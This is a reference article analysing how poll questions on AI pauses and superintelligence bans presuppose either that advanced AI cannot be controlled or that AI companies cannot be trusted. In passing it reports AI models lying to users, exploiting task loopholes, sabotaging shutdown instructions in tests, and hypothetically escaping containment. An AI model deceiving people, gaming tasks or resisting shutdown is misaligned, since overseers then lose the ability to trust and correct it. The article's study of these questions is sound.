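# How polling questions on AI pauses and superintelligence bans assume a view of the risk

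## What two views of AI risk are at issue, and how can a poll question assume one?

Since 2023 pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked the public whether governments should slow, pause, regulate or ban the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and majorities have mostly favoured restraint. Many of the questions concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which some pollsters call "smarter-than-human" or "superhuman" AI. Few respondents have studied the subject, so pollsters often describe the danger before asking what to do about it. But people who worry about advanced AI disagree about where the danger comes from.

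A risk diagnosis explains why advanced AI is dangerous, as distinct from proposing how to deal with the danger. The control diagnosis is that the technology itself is dangerous because nobody can control it, either in principle or with present methods. The trust diagnosis is that somebody might be able to make advanced AI safe, but the public cannot rely on the companies developing it to do so.

Many people hold both views, but they are distinct. If the control diagnosis is right, a superintelligence would be dangerous even if the most conscientious developer in the world built it. The trust diagnosis implies that the danger would remain even if researchers found a dependable method of control, because a company in a hurry might not use it.

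### The two statements behind the polls

Two public statements prompted most of the polling. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised both. The earlier one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. This was a call for a pause, meaning a halt to some AI development for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded.

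The signatories gave both kinds of reasons. They described AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", which is a concern that present methods don't give people control over AI. They also wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is a complaint about who decides.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* came out on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only after scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep the result under control, and only with "strong public buy-in". The first condition addresses the control diagnosis. The second concerns consent,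 and a person could insist on it even if they thought the technology was perfectly manageable.

A conditional ban ends once a stated condition holds, while an outright ban has no such condition. The October statement is plainly conditional, but its supporters have not agreed on what to call it. Hardin (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the same text an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium", and the institute's newsletter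 was headlined *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. If signatories can read one sentence in such different ways, poll respondents who see a paraphrase of it for a few seconds probably do too.

### The control diagnosis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds the control diagnosis in its strong form. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the search for a safe design will fail because "no such design is possible". He argues that a mechanism able to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, so its builders would need a controlled superintelligence before they could make one. He adds that nobody can verify complex software completely, that each safety patch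 brings new weaknesses, and that defenders have to cover every possible failure because an attacker needs only one opening. If control fails, Yampolskiy writes, "it doesn't matter who programmed" the system.

Much of Yampolskiy's argument is against the possibility of perfect and permanent control. He grants that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, but objects that anything short of complete safety is too little when human extinction is at stake. A reader who would tolerate a small remaining risk can accept many of his points and still reject his conclusion. His argument also depends heavily on the claim that a controller must match the intelligence of what it controls. He supports this claim largely by observing that nobody has shown the contrary, which puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible.

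Yampolskiy quotes a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), between two senses of "impossible". The word can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy is seeking a proof. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he had only ever used the word in the second sense, and thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get round to solving it in time.

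That is the other form of the control diagnosis, which holds that control is unsolved with present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and four of their colleagues at MIRI based a policy on it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.). The paper starts from how developers make current AI. An automated training process sets a model's hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, and no one can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Users can still word requests to get round a model's restrictions, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues reason that if developers cannot fix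 these comparatively easy problems, they are not on course to solve the harder problem of controlling a superintelligence before somebody builds one.

Predicting tomorrow's failures from today's is a judgement, and they say openly that they will not defend it in full. They do not need to, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so doubt about control is enough to justify stopping. Yampolskiy's version of the argument requires much greater certainty.

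### The trust diagnosis

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told a Senate subcommittee that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

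In her explanation, even companies "trying hard to do the right thing" have reason to hurry, because they need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, compete for a small pool of talent, and face pressure from investors and rivals to move quickly. She testified that in some of these companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do beforehand, when the safety work should determine the launch date.

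Other proponents are less charitable to AI companies. In the AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), three campaigning organisations accused industry leaders of calling for regulation in public while lobbying in private against meaningful accountability, and concluded that "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option". Accountable Tech (2023), one of the three, presented the framework on 10 August as an antidote to self-regulation. Persuasion's essay *The Case for AI Regulation* similarly argues that a self-interested company, or a hand-picked group of companies, "can't be trusted to get it right". It calls for government oversight and rejects the idea that AI is too powerful to govern.

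Toner's position does not fit neatly into one view. She told the senators that current safety methods are "bandaids", that many experts fear losing control of AI smarter than humans, and that she does not know how hard control will turn out to be. Her case against leaving matters to the companies rests on their incentives, so it applies whether control proves hard or easy.

### What each diagnosis asks for

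If control is impossible in principle, the demand that follows is an outright ban, which Yampolskiy now makes. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that "a pause is not enough" and that the ban has to be permanent. But in the 2022 paper he asked only that people consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, along with more money for safety research. In the University of Louisville's *Q&A*, he opposed developing superintelligence until somebody produces proof of a safety mechanism that works at any level of intelligence. That conditional ban is effectively permanent for someone who thinks the proof cannot exist, so he can support either wording without changing his mind.

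A conditional ban fits better if controlling superintelligence is an unsolved problem rather than an impossible one. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers have solved the critical problems. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. Their proposed agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

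If the problem is that developers can't be trusted, the remedy is for others to check their work and make them pay for the damage they cause. Toner asked for transparency requirements, audits by federally licensed outside auditors, whistleblower protections, clear liability for harm, and oversight that the government can step up as AI advances. The first principle of the AI Now Institute framework is to enforce existing laws vigorously. More recent proposals involve private inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes schemes in which the state licenses independent organisations to certify developers. It contrasts these with mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk.

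The two views disagree mainly over whether licensing can work, which requires an inspector to be able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Toner concedes that the science of measuring AI risk is extremely immature, but she concludes that the government should require disclosure now, fund the research, and build up its ability to respond.

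In practice the demands overlap a good deal. A person who distrusts the companies might support a pause to allow time to set up outside auditors and regulators, which do not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for both a pause and new regulators, audits and liability rules. Scher and colleagues expect that some people will back a halt without sharing their worry about control, because a halt would also reduce unemployment caused by AI, misuse and international instability. Support for a pause therefore does not show, on its own, which view of the risk a person holds.

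### What goes into a poll

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions, whom they sample and when they ask. Many commercial polls use opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward, and may differ from the rest of the population. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, but only for characteristics they have measured. For example, if young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each young man's answer counts for more.

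The margin of error is how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, it is about 3 percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. Pollsters often quote a similar figure for opt-in panels, but this assumes that weighting has made the panel behave like a random sample. The margin is larger for a comparison between groups. In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different wordings; with 500 people in each half, the gap between the halves has a margin of about 6 points.

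This arithmetic doesn't account for how the questions are worded. A survey's sponsor pays for it and may also write the questions, choose which results to publish and supply the headline. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, released a national poll with its October 2025 statement, and Hardin reported that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A sponsor with a cause can commission a sound poll, but the questions still deserve a close reading.

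### When a question presupposes a diagnosis

A presupposition is a claim that a question assumes, so that neither "yes" nor "no" disputes it. Suppose a council asks residents, "Should we close the unsafe bridge this summer?" A resident who answers "no" objects to the closure but not to the word "unsafe". The test for a presupposition is therefore whether a respondent who answers "no" still accepts the claim.

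"Accept" here describes what her answer commits her to when read literally. She may privately think the bridge is sound and answer "no" for that reason. The council's results will not distinguish her from a neighbour who thinks the bridge is dangerous but needs it to get to work.

The question "Do you agree that the bridge is unsafe?" asks the respondent to judge a claim. It presupposes nothing about safety, because answering "no" rejects the claim. Its weakness is instead acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever its content. A question can also suggest a view without presupposing it, as when the council writes, "Some engineers say the bridge is unsafe. Should we close it?" A resident who answers "no" may think those engineers are mistaken, since she has accepted only that some engineers hold the view. The sentence about the engineers may still sway her,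 but it would take an experiment to find out whether it does.

### Six places to look

The following list is this reference's own reading aid, not an established instrument of survey research. A pollster can put a diagnosis in any of six places:

1. The preamble, which is the information a respondent reads before the question. Here the difference between a flat assertion and a view credited to "some experts" matters most.
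2. The description of the AI. "Smarter than humans" describes what a system can do; "uncontrollable" also settles whether anyone can manage it.
3. The condition for lifting a ban. "Until scientists show that it is safe" implies that they have not shown it yet, and also that they might.
4. The actor named. A pollster can write "companies", "researchers" or "Big Tech", and can attach a motive to any of them.
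5. The alternative offered. A ban looks different beside careful regulation than it does beside a race with no rules.
6. The answer options. In a forced choice, the respondent has to pick between two stated positions, sometimes with "not sure" allowed. If one position joins a ban to a reason for it, a person who wants the ban for some other reason has nowhere else to go.

Here is a question invented to carry the control diagnosis:

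> *This question is invented.* Nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than humans. Should the government ban companies from building it until scientists prove it is safe, or let companies build it as fast as they can?

The preamble presents the diagnosis as a fact. Respondents who choose to let companies build cannot dispute it, so the question passes the test for a presupposition. The question describes the AI neutrally and names companies without criticising them. The condition repeats the preamble in a milder form, that nobody has yet proved such AI safe. It also leaves open the possibility that somebody will, which fits the view of Scher and colleagues better than Yampolskiy's. The alternative, building "as fast as they can", excludes Toner's audits and licences. If the pollster changed the opening to "Some researchers say that nobody knows how to control", the question would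 suggest the diagnosis rather than presuppose it, but the condition would still presuppose that proof of safety is missing.

And here is one invented to carry the trust diagnosis:

> *This question is invented.* Should an independent government agency decide when a powerful new AI system is safe enough to release, or should that decision stay with AI companies, which put profit ahead of safety?

This question has no preamble and sets no condition for lifting a ban. It conveys a view of the risk through its description of the companies, so anyone who prefers to leave the decision with them has to accept that they put profit first. The wording also assumes that some powerful systems will be safe enough to release and that an agency could recognise them, which Scher and colleagues deny. A respondent who shares their view would probably choose the agency as the lesser evil, and the pollster would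 count her as a supporter of regulation. If the pollster deleted the final clause, respondents would have to decide for themselves how far to trust the companies.

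## Which poll questions assume that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Few poll questions assume outright that advanced AI cannot be controlled. The earliest ban questions, from 2023, describe the AI by its intelligence and don't mention control. Later pollsters mentioned control, either by describing the AI as escaping it or by making proof of control the condition for building the AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that argues for government oversight of AI, went further and asked voters to agree that there is a serious risk of losing control.

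### "Smarter than humans"

The Sentience Institute, which studies how Americans regard AI systems, polled 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, asked respondents how far they agreed with various statements. One was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." Another supported a "global ban on data centers that are large enough to train" AI of that kind. The institute's later summary, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, reports that 63% agreed with the first and 64% with the second.

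Neither statement contains a diagnosis in any of the six places. They have no preamble, no condition for lifting the ban, no named actor and no alternative, and respondents chose a point on a scale of agreement. "Smarter than humans" describes what the AI can do. People can agree with the ban because they think a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, because they expect to lose their jobs to it, or because they think its owners would abuse it.

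The wording is neutral, although a 2023 piece by Yudkowsky inspired some of Pauketat and colleagues' risk and safety items. Yudkowsky wants a ban because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but respondents saw only the demand for a ban, not his reason for it.

Other answers in the same survey make it hard to attribute the 63% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI to worry about control. In the institute's summary, even more respondents supported global bans on developing "AI-enhanced humans" (71%) and "robot-human hybrids" (72%). Fear of an uncontrollable machine is an unlikely reason to ban a human with an implant. A general willingness to prohibit strange-sounding technology would explain the pattern at least as well.

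Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "artificial general intelligence" meant, because the researchers deliberately left it undefined. About a third (34%) believed it already existed, and 24% believed superintelligence did, so some who agreed with the ban may have had existing systems such as ChatGPT in mind.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may also have inflated support. The researchers tested one policy with opposite wordings. 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. Because these add up to 108%, at least 8% of respondents agreed with both statements, if much the same people had opinions on each. The ban items had no reversed version, so nobody knows how much of the 63% came from people who would also have agreed with the opposite.

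One AIMS statement addresses control directly: "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems." Anyone who disagrees holds some version of the view that advanced AI cannot be controlled, and a researcher could compare people's responses to this statement with their answers on the ban. Pauketat and colleagues instead reversed its scores and averaged them with those for two other statements, that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that AI safety is among the world's most important issues, to make an "AI Risk" index. A person can score fairly high on that index while being confident that humans will stay in control, as long as she thinks safety is important.

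A few weeks later, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, according to the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023). In the most widely reported result, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

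The magazine, though, quotes part of the question as concerning "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", which is a much weaker aim than preventing it. Its headline uses stronger wording, with superintelligence prevented "from ever being achieved". A voter who wants ten more years to prepare would support a delay but reject permanent prevention. None of these phrases mentions control. A preamble could have mentioned it, since news reports seldom reproduce preambles, so the quoted wording shows at most that the proposal itself did not say why superintelligence would be a risk.

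This 63% matches the AIMS result only by coincidence, because the two percentages have different bases. Pauketat and colleagues left out respondents who had no opinion before calculating agreement, while the AI Policy Institute counted them. If the AI Policy Institute had dropped its 21% of "don't knows", its figure would have been 63 out of 79, or about 80%. The AIMS figure would fall if it included respondents with no opinion. Both surveys found that supporters of a ban outnumber opponents.

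### From intelligence to escape in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to survey British voters on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports 60% support for an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI. The announcement is weak evidence of the exact wording because it paraphrases the questions and is loosely edited (it puts the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union in 2017). As paraphrased, the treaty question resembles the AIMS statements in that it describes the AI by its intelligence and gives no reason for the ban.

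In the same poll, 74% of voters wanted public policy to prevent AI from "rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities", while 60% wanted it to prevent AI from acquiring them at all. So about 14% seem to have objected to the speed but not to superhuman AI itself. This is hard to reconcile with the strong control diagnosis, on which a superintelligence that arrives slowly is as deadly as one that arrives quickly. It fits better with the view that control is unsolved, because slower progress gives researchers more time, and with the trust diagnosis, because it gives regulators more time too.

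ControlAI reports that, in another item, 69% of voters wanted limits on AI models "that we don't currently understand", with 11% opposed. This wording comes closer to describing the AI as uncontrollable, since people can hardly be sure of controlling what they do not understand. But it only describes a category, so respondents could support the limits without believing that any current model belongs to it. Similarly, a resident can support closing "unsafe bridges" while believing that every bridge in town is sound, whereas the phrase "the unsafe bridge" would imply that one exists. In its announcement, ControlAI says that many current models are "blackbox models" which even AI scientists cannot easily understand, and concludes that the limits would already cover many products in use. Respondents may never have considered that conclusion.

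ControlAI and YouGov ran another poll, of 2,344 UK adults, on 16 and 17 January 2025. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, the same share that had supported the treaty fifteen months earlier. Support was 63% for prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve", meaning redesign itself to be more capable and then use the improved version to do so again. It was 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, meaning escape the computer system its developers run it on.

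Of the descriptions of AI in ControlAI's polling, this one most plainly assumes that developers cannot control it. Developers have by definition failed to contain an AI that can break out, but they may or may not have failed to contain one that is smarter than humans. The 15-point difference is what one would expect if people worry more about losing control of AI than about its intelligence. It isn't a clean test, because ControlAI did not randomly assign the descriptions to different people, and "break out" is much more vivid than "recursively self-improve", which many respondents were probably meeting for the first time.

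The ban that the 75% endorsed is also rather modest, because it covers only AI that can escape. An engineer who is confident that her company can contain a superintelligence could support it, since she would expect the ban not to apply to her company's product. Scher and colleagues would support it too, but they would expect it to cover every superintelligence that anybody knows how to build. So the item with the most language about lost control is compatible with complete optimism about control, as long as the optimist takes it to ban only AI that can escape and expects a good design to prevent escape.

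### What the Future of Life Institute's 64% contains

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the survey and published it three days before its October 2025 statement. Bryson Gillette, an American communications firm, questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points and describes all respondents as "randomly selected". For the panel members, this can only mean that they were drawn at random from people who had already joined.

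Before answering questions about "Superhuman AI", respondents read a description that defines it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description is reasonably careful: it calls the subject controversial, attributes the claim of "enormous benefits" to proponents and of "extreme risks" to critics, and doesn't claim that anybody can or cannot control the result. Two details lean towards the control diagnosis, however. The description lists planning that can "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" among the things superhuman AI could do. It also reports that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. A respondent could easily infer that humans would be unable to keep up, but the pollster leaves that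 inference to her, so the description suggests the diagnosis without presupposing it.

A stronger prompt appeared elsewhere in the questionnaire, where respondents rated possible reasons not to develop superhuman AI, including AI systems "becoming impossible to control". The institute's report presents these ratings well before the answers on whether anyone should develop the technology. If the questionnaire ran in the same order, respondents had already been asked explicitly about uncontrollable AI when they reached the main question.

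That question asked how developers should go about building superhuman AI, if at all. The options, as the report paraphrases them, included never developing it, developing it "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", developing it through normal business processes, and developing it as quickly as possible. Based on the answers, the analysts labelled 64% of adults "not bought in" to development under current conditions, 16% "ambiguous" and 16% "bought in".

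The 64% therefore combines two answers. According to the report, 30% of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which this reference calls an outright ban. By subtraction, about 34% wanted it developed only after somebody had confirmed that it was safe and could be controlled, which this reference calls a conditional ban.

The Future of Life Institute has described this figure inconsistently. Near the top, its web summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), correctly reports that 64% think developers should wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, or should never build it. Further down, it attaches the figure only to people who want no superhuman AI until there is "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable (64%)", then adds "never" as if it were not already included. Hardin's press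 release for the institute omitted "never" and described the whole 64% as people who would wait for scientists to agree. That description makes the public look more united behind the October statement than it was, since nearly half of the 64% chose "never", which has no condition attached.

"Scientific agreement" is also an addition. It echoes the "broad scientific consensus" called for in the October statement, but the paraphrase in the full report mentions only "confirming" and doesn't specify who does it, so it could be a company's own safety team.

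The survey also contains a second 64%, which is easy to confuse with the first. In a separate set of items, respondents said whether they supported or opposed various approaches to developing advanced AI. The institute's summary reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe. This item concerned advanced AI in general, and respondents did not have to choose between the pause and other approaches. In the same set, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 12% opposed strong regulation, and about 73% wanted regulation like that of pharmaceuticals. Since 73 and 64 add up to 137, at least 37% of respondents supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Many people were probably expressing a wish for caution rather than treating the items as competing plans, although someone could consistently support a pause now and slow development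 later.

The answers of the least knowledgeable respondents are consistent with acquiescence, which would lead people to support conflicting proposals. According to the full report, among people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can currently do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% supported unrestricted development.

For "expert-level" AI, which the institute describes as matching skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, 17% said never and 40% would wait for proof of control and safety, for a total of 57%. When the question was about superhuman AI instead, the share saying "never" was 13 points higher and the share wanting to wait was about 6 points lower. Because these changes partly offset each other, the total rose by only 7 points. The change in the AI's described abilities is the obvious explanation, but the preamble also changed, with critics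 warning of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme" ones from superhuman AI.

The institute also reports that opposition rises with knowledge. On superhuman AI, 72% of high scorers on the capabilities quiz were "not bought in", compared with 49% of low scorers. The quiz partly tested beliefs about control, so the gap may not simply show that people who understand AI fear it more. The quiz counted it as correct to say that today's AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent people from shutting it down, and fewer than half of respondents gave either answer. There is evidence for both claims, so the institute's scoring was reasonable. But people who already believe that AI resists control earn a higher knowledge score for that belief, which could also lead them to oppose developing more powerful AI. These were only some of the sixteen items, so they may account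 for only part of the gap.

### Three statements about control

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The survey used opt-in web panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. Three consecutive items asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement about control.

The first statement had two sentences. The first sentence warned of "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they grow more powerful, and the second called on Congress to ensure that somebody addresses the risk. In all, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. This is the closest that any of these pollsters came to stating the control diagnosis, but it is milder than either version that Yampolskiy and the MIRI authors defend. It implies that people control these systems now and that Congress can address the risk of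 losing that control, so it does not treat control as impossible.

The statement doesn't strictly presuppose the risk, because a voter who disagrees may be rejecting the first sentence. But she may instead accept the first sentence and want Congress to stay out of it. A voter who thinks the danger is exaggerated but would still like Congress to look into it has no suitable answer. The pollster has tied a policy to a reason for it and allowed one response to both, which is the sixth place on the list, so the result cannot show how many people accept the first sentence. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own account of the survey, labels the result "Congress should ensure the loss-of-control risk is addressed". The label omits the claim that the risk is serious, which voters also had to accept to agree.

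The second statement is the closest of the three to a ban. It states that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" and that the restriction should last "until they can demonstrate they can control them". It drew 82% agreement and 8% disagreement. The condition assumes that the companies have not yet demonstrated control. But the statement does not mention the law, and people can think that companies should not do something without wanting the government to forbid it. When the same survey offered voters a prohibition on more powerful AI, only 21% chose it over mandatory safety rules.

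The AI Policy Institute also shortens this statement, to "Don't build smarter-than-human AI until it can be controlled". The original makes companies responsible for showing that they can control what they build, while the short form mentions only whether the AI can be controlled. A reader of the chart would think the 82% measures voters' views on whether control is possible, but voters were judging a requirement that companies show they can control their AI.

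The third statement got the most agreement, 86% to 6%: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The AI Policy Institute says it asked because frontier models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests, and because researchers regard reliable shutdown as an open problem. Voters did not see this explanation and may well have thought of the red button on a factory machine, which seems hard to oppose. If the wording assumes anything about control, it assumes that a guarantee is possible. Yampolskiy would have difficulty agreeing with the statement, since he denies that anyone could give such a guarantee for a superintelligence.

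Later research gives another reason not to assume that people who support an off switch are worried about losing control of AI. The August 2026 work by Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, covered six proposed interventions, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, and a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. In an earlier round, respondents supported all six whether or not they worried about future catastrophic risks from AI.

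Agreeing with any of the AI Policy Institute's three statements means favoring caution, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised all three percentages. If voters were given the statements in the order printed in the toplines, the first, with its "serious risk of losing control", served as an introduction to the other two.

### What "until proven safe" leaves open

By 2025, ban questions that mentioned control usually made proof of it a condition for lifting the ban. Support for such a ban reveals little about how supporters see the risk. Suppose a council proposes to close a bridge until engineers show that it is safe. A resident who thinks the foundations are beyond repair can vote for the proposal, expecting the closure to be permanent, and so can a resident who expects an inspector to clear the bridge on Friday.

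Opinions vary even more about superintelligence. Yampolskiy takes "until" to mean "never", while Scher and colleagues think it could mean decades. Someone who thinks AI companies' present methods are nearly good enough would read the same condition as a safety test and expect the companies to pass it. A poll that offers only this condition counts all of them as supporters of the same policy.

The Future of Life Institute's main question is better in this respect than most because it offered "never" as a separate answer. People who expected or wanted a permanent ban could say so, and 30% did. But the answers still don't show whether respondents think advanced AI can be controlled. Someone who believes control is possible might answer "never" because she thinks nobody should hold that much power, or because she doesn't want machines to outdo people. The conditional answer might also attract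 people who doubt that AI can be controlled but see no harm in going ahead if they turn out to be wrong.

The condition presupposes that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe. Even the most enthusiastic developer can accept this, because superintelligence does not exist, just as an aircraft maker can accept that no one has certified next decade's aircraft. People who disagree about control disagree about whether a proof of safety is possible, how hard it would be and who could be trusted to judge it, and the condition assumes no answer to those questions.

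Polls also differ in which activity they make conditional on proof of safety. Demand Progress, a progressive campaigning organisation, asked 2,000 American adults between 6 and 11 September 2025 whether AI companies should have "to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public" (*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute asked instead about proof before development.

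| Question | What has to wait | What somebody must show | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, main question (2025) | Developing superhuman AI | That it "can be controlled and made safe" | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, pause item (2025) | Developing advanced AI | Safety | Not stated |
| Demand Progress (2025) | Releasing AI systems to the public | Safety | AI companies |
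| AI Policy Institute, second control statement (2026) | Building AI smarter than humans | Control | AI companies |
| AI Policy Institute, ban option (2026) | Building AI more powerful than today's | Safety | Whoever does the research |

A company that has to prove safety before release can build the system, test it privately and present the results. Drug trials work this way, and the approach suits dangers that arise when the public gets hold of a product. Demand Progress had just asked about such dangers, including AI helping to develop biological weapons. If the company has to prove safety before development, it has no system to test, so the proof would have to come from theory or from experiments on weaker systems that may behave differently. Anyone who believes advanced AI cannot be controlled will insist on proof before development, because they think a superintelligence could do damage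 from inside the laboratory.

Respondents may not have noticed how demanding it is to require proof of safety before AI is built. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, support for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, "with extensive testing before deployment", was somewhat higher than support for an immediate pause until safety is proven. People who like both probably picture something like a drug trial in each case. If a pollster explained that the pause would stop anyone from building the system to be tested, some might prefer the regulation, while others might see that restriction as the whole point of a pause. Pollsters would learn more about how respondents see the risk from either reaction than from the current answers.

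The AI Policy Institute's ban option shows how wording can favour one reading of a condition. The option would make more powerful AI illegal "for the time being", and allow it after researchers have done enough work "to prove that these systems would be safe". Both phrases encourage respondents to see the ban as temporary and the proof as a matter of time. The institute's report calls the ban "explicitly temporary", although its charts label it "an outright ban". The ban is conditional in the sense used here, and would be temporary only if the research could succeed.

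Most of these conditions also leave the standard of proof unspecified. Airline passengers call flying safe while knowing that aircraft occasionally crash, whereas Yampolskiy would accept only complete safety. "Safe" in a poll question could mean either standard or anything in between, and respondents have a few seconds to pick one, probably without noticing that they are doing so.

The word "controllable" also leaves open who would control the AI. A company that could steer a superintelligence exactly as it pleased would fully satisfy the AI Policy Institute's second statement. A respondent who had agreed with that statement because she feared an uncontrollable machine could then drop her objection, but one who had agreed because she distrusts the company would have more to worry about than before.

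## Which poll questions assume that AI companies cannot be trusted?

Pollsters usually ask people whether they trust AI companies rather than assuming that the companies cannot be trusted. Respondents can therefore say that they trust them, though most express some distrust. The share who do depends on whom the pollster names and what respondents would be trusting them to do. Two pollsters came closer to assuming distrust. One asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and the other included an answer option that attributed a motive to companies.

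### The 82% who did not trust tech executives

YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In the same survey, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not.

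The announcement words the trust result in two ways. Its opening says most voters don't trust executives "to self-regulate their use of AI", but its list of findings says "to regulate AI". These are different jobs. A voter might trust Microsoft to decide how its own staff use AI without wanting its chief executive to write the rules for everyone else. She might even think him honest and competent and still believe that elected politicians should make the law.

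Voters could answer either version by saying that they trusted executives, so neither assumes that executives are untrustworthy. The results also don't show what voters wanted instead. Since 82% distrusted executives and 56% supported a federal agency, at least 26% of voters distrusted executives without supporting the agency. Some of them may have distrusted the government as well. Axios cites a KPMG study in which only 49% of Americans were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

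At least 54% of voters both distrusted executives and wanted AI to slow down, but one opinion may not have led to the other. In the same survey, 86% believed AI could "accidentally cause a catastrophic event". Someone who fears accidents can want AI to slow down and still think well of everyone involved.

### Writing the distrust into the question

In its *AIPI Survey*, the AI Policy Institute later asked people whether they agreed with the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry." In the online poll of 1,053 people, which had a margin of error of 4.9 points, 73% agreed, 14% disagreed and 12% were not sure. The published results give the date as 3 May but no year. It was almost certainly 2024, because the institute launched in August 2023 and weighted this sample to the 2020 election. By May 2025 a pollster would normally have used the 2024 election.

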